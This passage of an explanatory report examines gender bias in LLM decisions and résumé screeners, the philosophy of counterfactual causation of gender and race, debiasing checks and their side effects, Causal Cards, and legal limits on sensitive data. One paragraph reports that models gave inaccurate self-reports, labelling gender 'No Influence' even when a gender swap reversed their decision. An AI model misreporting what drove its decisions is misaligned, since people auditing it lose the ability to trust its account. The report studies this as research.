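| Qwen3-Max | 2.0% | 5.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% | 8.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.0% | 9.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 8.5% | 9.9% | 77.6% |
| GLM4-9B | 3.3% | 5.7% | 85.9% |

The last column gives the share of reversals that favour the woman, meaning that the model supports her proposal in both arrangements. If a model were only reacting to wording, this share would be near 50%, so the three Qwen models clearly favour women's proposals. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where 31% of reversals favour the man. Those may be noise, in which case about as many of the reversals favouring the woman are probably noise too. Removing both leaves a net advantage for women in 3.7% of decisions, compared with 9.1% for Qwen3-14B.

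Liu and colleagues also count how often each model supports the woman's proposal across all the mixed pairs, which ranges from 51.8% to 54.6%. They present this as a broader measure pointing the same way, but it isn't separate evidence. If a decision doesn't reverse, the model supports the man's proposal once and the woman's once, so the overall share must equal

50% + reversal rate × (share favouring the woman − 50%).

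For GPT-4o-mini, this gives 50% + 7.4% × 34.9%, or 52.6%, which is the figure they report.

Random answers are an unlikely explanation. The researchers used a setting that makes outputs nearly deterministic, and when they ran Qwen2.5-7B three times, its answers were almost identical. The prompt also asked whether gender had influenced the decision, which might have drawn attention to gender. When the researchers dropped that request for Qwen3-Max, reversals after a swap rose from 5.6% to 7.4%, so the request may have suppressed the effect in that model at least.

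The models' own reports of gender's influence were unreliable. When a swap reversed a decision, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max always labelled gender as having "No Influence" in at least one of the two arrangements. This happened in over 96% of reversals for the other two Qwen models, 77% for GLM4-9B, and under 7% for the two Llama models, which usually chose "Indirect Influence". The low rates don't necessarily mean that the Llama models' reports are more accurate, because a model that always answered "Indirect Influence" would have a rate of zero.

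Reversals were slightly more common in dilemmas with severe consequences (6.8%) than in ordinary ones (6.0%), averaged over all comparisons of versions. They were concentrated where a model had no strong preference between the two values, and its overall ranking of values barely changed. Five of the seven models are small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and none of the dilemmas involves screening applicants, so a bias towards women's proposals here doesn't imply a bias towards women in hiring.

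### The objection that gender can't change on its own

Auditors often call the result of such a test "the effect of gender". On the standard counterfactual view, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains for race, identifying such an effect requires asking how someone would have fared if only that attribute had been different. Critics doubt that this question makes sense.

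Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that if race is a system of social meanings built up through slavery, segregation and other institutions, a person's race couldn't change while everything else about them stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is the real difficulty, rather than the statisticians' objection that nobody can manipulate a person's race. An experiment that changes "only race" has to reduce race to signs such as skin colour or a name.

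Her example of a high-school diploma shows how this affects tests with paired résumés. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods in American cities with worse schools, so an employer may read the same diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé. A researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, or add a test score, but each choice changes what the employer infers, so no way of matching the applicants is neutral with respect to race.

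Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex. They focus on modularity, the assumption that one arrow in a causal graph can change while the others stay as they are. Measuring the effect of sex within one Berkeley department, such as mathematics, relies on this assumption, because the sex on the application form has to change while the choice of department stays fixed. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, being a woman would mean something different, and admissions committees might respond to it differently.

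Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with being Catholic. Practices such as attending Sunday Mass help make Catholicism what it is, so they aren't results of some separate Catholic essence. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would be strange to assume that "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore supplement causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social category.

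This criticism is weaker against a test of a model than against a claim about society. A screener's formula stays the same when an auditor edits a résumé, so the auditor can still say that changing Anna's gender field adds 4 points. The criticism does apply if the auditor calls those points the effect of gender itself, or claims that Anna would have had eight years of experience as a man.

An auditor can also test whether a résumé item counts differently for men and women. Suppose a model gives Anna and Thomas 70 points each when their résumés show no career break, but gives Thomas 68 and Anna 62 when both show one. Changing the name has no effect on the score without the break but changes it by 6 points with the break, so the model penalises career breaks more heavily in women.

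### Two replies

Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) proposes studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. Greiner's earlier blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, explains that under this approach the cause begins to act when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race or gender. The analysis can hold fixed everything that happened before then, including the person's education.

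Greiner adds that this works only if we don't hold the decision-maker responsible for earlier events. Under employment law, an employer usually isn't responsible for discrimination that someone else committed before the applicant applied. But a university that gives women's sports less money because fewer women are interested may not have the same excuse, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests.

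The proposal suits models well because it needs a specific decision-maker, and a model is one that receives its input at a definite moment. The auditor only has to change the signal in that input, and needn't decide whether the model perceives anything. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, another post on the same blog, concedes that the proposal can't answer questions that lack a specific decision-maker, such as the effect of gender on salaries nationwide. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) offers a related approach that treats race as a collection of elements, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, some of which a researcher can change.

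Kohler-Hausmann points out that Greiner and Rubin's approach assumes that how the perception arises makes no difference. An auditor can check this by signalling gender in several ways. If a pronoun changes the score by 1 point, a first name by 4 and an explicit label by 9, there is no single effect of signalled gender, and the auditor should report a separate figure for each signal.

She also rejects the idea that people first see a neutral applicant and then add race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this point in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, arguing that perceptions of race and of a person's other features partly constitute each other. If so, changing a name may also change how an employer perceives the rest of the résumé. In an audit of a model, this effect would appear as an interaction, like the extra penalty for Anna's career break.

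Marcellesi instead defends race itself as a cause. He rejects the argument that a person's race could not have been different, so its effect is undefined and race can't be a cause. He replies that some real causes may not fit the statisticians' definition, and that an experiment on race is at least conceivable. Scientists could randomly assign biological and environmental factors to embryos 30 days after conception, using genetic engineering and swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and probably impossible in practice, but neither fact makes the effect of race undefined.

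He also raises three problems for the move to perceptions:

- It seems arbitrary to speak of perceived race but not of perceived work experience.
- When many employers contribute to a wage gap, it's unclear whose perception is the cause.
- If an employer infers race from skin colour, and the two don't match perfectly, the employer is discriminating by skin colour and not by race.

The first two hardly apply to an audit of one model, because all of its inputs, including work experience, are records or signals, and there is only one decision-maker. The third does apply, since a name doesn't always match a person's gender. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so a screener that marks down women's names may also mark down an Italian man.

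Marcellesi wrote six years before Kohler-Hausmann, and his argument is mainly about whether a person's race could have been different. It doesn't settle her objection that someone whose race changed would not otherwise be the same person. His embryo experiment doesn't require the person to stay otherwise the same, because everything after conception could change too. The closest counterpart in an audit is the total effect of race, not the result of changing a single field.

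### What an audit can conclude under each view

Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the auditor can conclude that Anna's recorded gender changes the screener's score by 4 points, or that gender changes it by 9 points if the college's name also counts as a signal. Her six years of experience count as background, provided the employer isn't responsible for them. That assumption is easier to accept for an outside applicant than for an employee seeking promotion, whose company may have given women fewer chances to gain experience.

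If the auditor extends Marcellesi's defence from race to gender, the total effect of 15 points is also meaningful, and the arrow gender → experience is a claim that can be true or false. But Marcellesi shows at most that such an effect exists. The auditor still needs evidence that Anna would have had two more years of experience as a man.

On Kohler-Hausmann's view, the auditor can report how each edit changes the score, but cannot describe any of the results as the effect of gender alone. Nor can the auditor tell just from the scores whether the screener discriminates. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with the same résumé and in the same skirt. If the man gets fewer offers, whether that is discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear. Likewise, to show that the screener discriminates, the auditor would have to argue that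 it is wrong to count Anna's shorter career against her, given why women's careers tend to be shorter. A screener that ignored the gender field could still discriminate in this way.

Changing only the gender field in the input from "woman" to "man" raised the score by 4 points. This finding is compatible with all three views, so an auditor can report it without first deciding what gender is.

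## What to establish before debiasing, and how to check the repair

Debiasing means changing the data, training, model or outputs to reduce an unwanted dependence on a protected attribute. A developer who learns that a résumé screener adds 4 points for men could delete the gender field. Depending on why the screener adds those points, this might fix the problem, shift the dependence to another part of the résumé, or remove a correction that was helping women.

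### Checks to make before a repair

Cheap checks come first, along with any whose failure would undermine the others.

1. Make sure that the evidence concerns the model's predictions and not only recorded outcomes. If it concerns outcomes alone, the fault may lie in past hiring, and the screener may not share it.
2. Find out how people entered the records and who assigned the labels. If managers shortlisted or rated men and women by different standards, an apparent effect may be false and a real one invisible. The auditor has to correct or allow for this before trusting later results that use the same records.
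3. Change the signals of gender in the input, and compare the result with a placebo edit. If nothing moves, the model probably doesn't use those signals, but it may use others. The auditor should then look for proxies before calling the model fair.
4. Relearn the graph from resampled data and under other defensible constraints. If an arrow comes and goes, or reverses, no repair should rest on it alone.
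5. Work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to remove the effect. If a weak one would be enough, the effect may not exist.
6. Measure the effect along each path, for narrower groups as well as on average. If the effect is tiny, a repair may do more harm than the fault. If the average is near zero because the model favours young women and penalises older ones, one adjustment for all women will help one group and hurt the other.
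7. Decide whether the path is acceptable. If it is, the model needs no repair on that path, however large the effect.

Some repairs need less of this evidence than others. Deleting a gender field mostly requires the input test, because the auditor can watch the score change. A repair that adjusts experience for the effect of gender on careers also needs the arrow gender → experience, a credible estimate of the effect's size, and a judgement that the employer shouldn't count the difference.

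### Which paths are acceptable

Anna loses 4 points for the gender field, 5 for the name of her women's college, and 6 for her two missing years of experience. Few people would defend the first deduction, and the second is hard to defend unless the college teaches less well than others. People will disagree about the third. An employer may argue that experienced staff do the job better, while a critic may argue that women have shorter careers because they do more of the caring at home, and that an employer shouldn't penalise them for it.

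People can agree on the graph and the 6 points but disagree about whether the path is unfair. As Zanna and colleagues put it, one account may treat a variable as a legitimate mediator while another treats it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage. The data seldom settle the disagreement, because they may record how much education people have but not who had access to it. The size of the problem is 4, 9 or 15 points, depending on which paths are judged unfair.

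Legal writers call the employer's defence business necessity. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) turns it into a rule that software can apply. The user lists the variables that count as necessary, and a path is acceptable if it passes through at least one of them. Listing only education permits sex → education → employment → salary, but not sex → employment → salary. Binkytė and colleagues used the same rule for mixed paths in the Adult data.

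The list also affects whether the permitted effects can be estimated from the data. Okanović and colleagues give a condition that guarantees they can: if a listed variable has a direct cause that sex affects, that cause must also be on the list. If education affects employment, an analyst who wants to permit employment but not education therefore needs stronger assumptions. Adding education only to make the estimate possible would settle an ethical question for statistical reasons.

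Zanna and colleagues want domain experts, lawyers and people affected by the decisions to take part in this judgement, and they want it kept separate from the technical analysis. It should also be made before the results are known, because an employer who has already seen that experience explains most of the gap has a strong reason to call experience legitimate.

### Matching the repair to the cause

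| Fault | Suitable repair | Possible result of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the gender field | Delete the field, or give everyone the same value | A proxy takes over the penalty, or a useful correction disappears |
| The model uses a proxy | Remove or recode the proxy | Other proxies remain, or the model loses real information about ability |
| The labels are biased | Obtain better labels | Accurate labels become inaccurate |
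| The sample is unrepresentative | Reweight it or collect more data | Faulty labels gain influence |

Deleting the gender field and retraining the model can increase the penalty on a proxy for gender. Suppose the screener learned its formula from managers' ratings, which gave men 4 extra points and took 5 from graduates of women's colleges. Among applicants with equal experience, half are women, and 30% of the women and none of the men went to a women's college. Without the gender field, the retrained model's penalty for the college is the gap between these graduates' average rating and everyone else's. Men make up 59% of everyone else, and their ratings include the extra 4 points, so the penalty grows from 5 points to 5 + 0.59 × 4, or about 7.4. If the developer instead trains with the gender field and then sets it to the same value for every applicant, the penalty stays at 5.

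The model may also be using the sensitive field to correct for bias in another input. Suppose referees give women 5 points less than men for the same performance, and the model has learned to add those points back. An auditor who switches the gender entry will find an advantage for women, but if the developer deletes the field, women will score 5 points below men who perform equally well. The red-car example works the same way.

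A repair for proxies works only if the graph identifies them correctly. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) gives the example of a linear predictor with two features, X₁ and X₂, where the graph wrongly omits the attribute's effect on X₂. Training penalises only unfairness as defined by the graph, so it doesn't limit the weight of X₂, and the bias in X₂ passes into the supposedly fair predictions. The opposite mistake is to treat a real qualification as a proxy. If more women than men hold a nursing certificate, a developer who removes the certificate from a screener for nurses will lower the scores of qualified women and cause the employer to hire worse nurses.

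A model trained on biased labels can still get a perfect fairness score. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are capable of a job, and managers rate all the capable men as good but only 30 of the capable women. A model that reproduces these ratings exactly has no errors for either sex when measured against them, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it turns away 20 capable women. The developer needs better labels, for instance from raters who can't see the candidates' names. Doubling the weight of every woman in training, in the mistaken belief that the data has too few women, would double the influence of the 20 wrong ratings.

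Changing accurate labels is harmful too. If women performed worse because the company gave them less training, raising their ratings would teach the model to expect performance that doesn't occur and give the company less reason to improve their training. The FairFace correction had a similar weakness, because the researchers adjusted men's probabilities without knowing whether the labels or the network were biased.

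Reweighting suits the earlier example, in which the employer interviewed every skilled woman but only half of the less skilled women. Counting each less skilled woman twice lowers women's average score from 0.5 to 0.4 and exposes the model's penalty, but the model still subtracts 0.1 from every woman's score. If the employer had interviewed everyone and the women who applied were more skilled, the same reweighting would count applicants who never existed.

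### Repairs that improve one measure only

Even a well-chosen repair may succeed only on the measure its designers had in mind. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained language models to predict people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. Their statistical gap is the difference between women and men in how often the model predicts the true occupation. Their causal gap is the difference in that rate when the same biographies are given female and then male pronouns and titles. The two main kinds of repair they tried were adding gender-swapped copies of the biographies to the training data and balancing the data by resampling or reweighting. The table gives the gaps for one model, ALBERT, in percentage points, as the root mean square over 28 occupations.

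| Training | Statistical gap | Causal gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 2.6 | 95.5% |
| With gender-swapped copies | 7.3 | 0.2 | 95.5% |
| Reweighted | 4.3 | 0.4 | 95.3% |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.1 | 95.4% |

Swapping nearly removed the causal gap but barely changed the statistical one. The researchers recommend combining repairs, though here reweighting alone did almost as well as the combination. The 0.2 is also less impressive than it looks. Training and testing swapped the same short list of words, which did not include first names, so a model could pass this test and still treat Anna differently from Thomas.

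In a simpler model that only counts words, Chen and colleagues set the weights of all the listed gender words to zero. The causal gap vanished for every occupation, but a statistical gap remained for most. Other words must account for the remaining gap, either as proxies for gender or because men and women in the same occupation do different work. Before the gender words were zeroed, the two gaps could have opposite signs. The model recognised female pastors 1.3 points more often than male ones, although changing a pastor's biography from male to female lowered recognition by 8.8 points.

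The statistical and causal measures also gave opposite results in a test on toxic comments. BERT flagged comments about women 2.8 points less often than comments about men, but changing a comment's gender from male to female made BERT 0.9 points more likely to flag it. Reweighting halved the statistical gap to 1.4 points but raised the causal gap from 0.9 to 1.4. Chen and colleagues write that swapping made the statistical gap worse, but the change, from 2.8 to 3.0, is within the variation between runs.

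The right target for the statistical gap may not be zero. In the training data, 10.0% of comments about women and 12.1% of comments about men were toxic, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 2.1 points. Reweighting overshot that figure. Swapping combined with oversampling (repeating examples from smaller groups) gave a statistical gap of 2.1 and a causal gap of 0.2, which may be about as good as a repair can get on these two measures.

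Older results for general language models also varied by measure. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) tested two repairs, gender-swapped training text and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They applied these to BERT and to GPT-2, an early text generator. Swapping lowered the share of sentence pairs in which GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped version from 56.9% to 55.0%. The percentages suggest that the test had 262 pairs, which would make this a drop of only five pairs. In six tests for associations between gendered names and topics such as career or science, GPT-2 had no significant associations before the repair and three afterwards.

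A model with no preference would make stereotyped choices 50% of the time, but the evaluation treats a lower score as less bias. After training on toxic comments, BERT scored 51.9% without gender repair and 42.4% with gender swapping, so the repair moved it further from neutral.

Jeoung and Diesner also used mediation analysis inside the models, treating individual neurons as mediators. They replaced "The engineer said that" with "The woman said that" and measured how much more likely "she" became relative to "he". The effect passed mainly through neurons in the first two layers. The average effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapping, and to 0.12 when they trained the model on toxic comments with no gender repair. They suggest that such training may itself reduce bias. But a competent model should rate "she" as more likely after "the woman", so an effect near zero may mean that the model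 can no longer match pronouns to nouns.

In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) looked for side effects more systematically. They applied 12 repairs in varying amounts to neural networks trained on Adult, Compas and a German credit dataset. For each of the six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, they learned a causal graph of 46 variables describing the repairs and their results. The graphs had 138 edges on average but shared only 14. This disagreement weakens their explanations of why a repair has side effects. It casts less doubt on the side effects themselves, because the researchers set the amount of each repair and could observe the results.

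The trade-offs depended heavily on how fairness was measured. When the repairs targeted sex in the Adult data, eight of the 12 improved either accuracy or the difference in selection rates but worsened the other. Only one did the same with accuracy and the ratio of those rates. A repair that cuts selection rates from 30% and 10% to 15% and 5%, for example, halves the difference but leaves the ratio at one third.

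A repair for one attribute can also harm another. In the Compas data, seven of the 12 repairs targeting race moved the error-rate gaps for race and sex in opposite directions. On the German data, some repairs made models fairer but more vulnerable to attacks, such as those that work out whose records were in the training data. No combination of measures showed this conflict between fairness and resistance to attack for more than five repairs, and some showed it for none, so the counts don't support Ji and colleagues' claim that it is inevitable.

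After a repair, the auditor should repeat the input test with signals of gender that the developer didn't use for the repair, such as first names if the repair swapped pronouns. The auditor also needs to compare the gap between predictions for men and women with the gap that accurate predictions would produce, and to measure accuracy for each group separately. The same measurements for race, age and any other protected attribute will show whether the repair has moved the problem. All of these checks require cases that weren't used in the repair.

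### Repairs when the graph is uncertain

A repair can pass these tests on one dataset and fail when the relationships between variables change. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, searched for such failures in six datasets. They learned an equivalence class of graphs from each dataset, fitted equations to every graph in the class, and used the equations to generate artificial datasets. Then they looked for two datasets on which the same practice had opposite effects on fairness, measured by the gap between groups in true positive rates.

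Two repairs that adjust a finished model's outputs did badly. Setting a separate cut-off for each group worked in five of 15 combinations of dataset and training method, and the other repair worked in two. With logistic regression on Adult, separate cut-offs narrowed the gap by 0.10 in one artificial dataset and widened it by 0.27 in another.

The evidence on deleting the protected attribute is harder to interpret. According to the study's text, deleting gender from Adult narrowed the gap by 0.13 under one graph and widened it by 0.09 under another, but neither figure appears in the results table for that dataset. The table does show a reversal for decision trees, from +0.06 to −0.06. For logistic regression, deletion never widened the gap, but the largest improvements came from models that had lost most of their predictive performance. On Adult, the gap shrank by 0.47 while the F1 score,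 which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.65. A model that identifies almost no high-income people has little room to treat the groups differently.

The search looks for the worst pair of datasets, so these failures may be rare in practice. Results on the original data varied much less. One of the study's main examples compares gender → occupation with occupation → gender. Monjezi and colleagues defend the second arrow by arguing that occupations shape how society sees gender, but an auditor who puts gender in the first tier would rule that arrow out. Their graphs also assume no hidden causes, and such causes could produce failures that the search would miss.

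Developers can also account for uncertainty in the graph during training. The cautious method in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) uses only variables that the attribute doesn't affect, but this can discard much of the information that makes predictions accurate. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (2026), Su, Tan and colleagues keep more variables and instead guard against the worst case.

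1. They sort the variables into those that the attribute definitely affects, those that it definitely doesn't, and those that it might. This takes only the edges next to the attribute and some extra independence tests.
2. They calculate how a person's prediction could change under every combination of the doubtful variables.
3. They adjust a trained model with a penalty for the largest change.

Suppose it's unclear whether gender affects an applicant's field of study or choice of region. Gender might affect neither, either one, or both, and depending on which is true, the applicant's score might change by 1, 3, 4 or 6 points. The method penalises the largest change, 6 points. Ten doubtful variables give 1,024 combinations, still far fewer than the number of possible graphs.

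Su and colleagues warn that one wrongly reversed edge can put a variable in the wrong category. Sorting variables may be simpler for gender than for other attributes. If nothing in the data can cause gender, and there are no hidden common causes or selection effects, then gender affects every variable associated with it. Grouping variables into clusters also reduces how much of the graph is needed, and Chikahara reports that this method could still enforce fairness when the clusters violated some of its conditions.

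In October 2026, Okanović and colleagues extended path-specific repairs from predictions to text. In their example, an analyst asks a language model for stories about fictional job applicants, including their education, employment and salary. The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary but accepts effects through education. Their software identifies the variables in the request, estimates their distribution in survey data, and obtains a causal diagram. It then removes the unwanted effects from the data, draws values for the applicant, and tells the language model to write a story that includes those values.

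They tested this with four language models on three US surveys and a synthetic population. When the software removed every effect, the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When it kept effects through education in the synthetic data, a salary gap remained, as intended.

The four models behaved alike largely because the values came from the adjusted data, not the models. The method doesn't change how a language model judges a real résumé. The researchers checked only the listed attributes, so a story could give a woman the same salary as a man and still describe her work in stereotyped terms. For the real surveys, they used the same kind of diagram to remove the effects and to measure what was left, so an error in the diagram could affect both steps.

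### Recording the evidence on a Causal Card

When an auditor's findings reach managers, the assumptions behind them tend to get lost. Zanna and colleagues designed their six-field Causal Card to accompany the findings. Here is how an auditor might complete one for Anna's screener.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | Shortlisting applicants. Claim: gender lowers women's scores through experience |
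| Causal representation | Three graphs learned from the employer's records, with gender in the first tier |
| Consequential assumptions and omissions | Women would have two more years of experience as men. The records omit caring duties |
| Stability and contestability | All three graphs contain the path, but its size depends on the assumed two years |
| Epistemic status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Governance response | Review how the screener uses experience. Make no claim about the exact size of the effect |

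The fifth field records whether a claim is stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. A stable claim holds up comparatively well across the plausible alternatives. The grade applies to a single claim, not the whole graph, so the claim that the gender field changes Anna's score by 4 points could be stable even though the claim about experience is assumption-sensitive.

The grades have no numerical thresholds, and Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to count, so two auditors could grade the same evidence differently. Zanna and colleagues also point out that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to approve a system and emphasise it when they want to delay a repair. A card makes this easier to spot but can't prevent it. Nobody has yet tested the cards on users, so it's unknown whether managers would read the qualifications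 or skip to the grade.

### Acting before the cause is settled

It is sometimes reasonable to act before the cause is resolved. Zanna and colleagues argue that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify extra precaution, depending on how severe and reversible the harm is, what alternatives exist, and whether anyone can monitor the result.

Suppose a screener rejects 2,000 applicants a month, and the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that 50 of them are women rejected because of their gender. If settling the question takes three months, waiting would mean 0.3 × 150 = 45 wrongful rejections on average. Having people reread all 6,000 rejected applications instead, at ten minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, or about 22 hours for each wrongful rejection if the readers caught them all. That seems a reasonable amount of work when someone's job is at stake, but not for a model that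 recommends films.

A precaution should help whichever explanation turns out to be true. Human review can catch mistakes that come from the gender field, a proxy or biased labels. Adding 5 points to every woman's score would help under some of these explanations but create a new bias under others. Review is risky too, because the reviewers may be the managers whose ratings trained the screener. In medicine, switching off a model that is probably biased could harm patients it was helping. Acting early doesn't strengthen the causal claim, so the card should still describe the cause as unresolved.

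### Legal limits on using sensitive data

Most of these checks require data on the protected attribute, which the law may restrict. In the EU, an amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that it widens the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data when "strictly necessary" to detect and reduce bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new Article 4a treats this as an exception. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards. The exception matters for race, ethnicity and health, which EU data-protection law lists as special categories. Gender isn't on that list, so an audit of gender needs only an ordinary legal basis. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment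 test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A repair that subtracts points from men's scores could therefore be illegal in hiring even if the diagnosis behind it were correct. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer can't discard test results because of their racial pattern without a strong basis in evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact.
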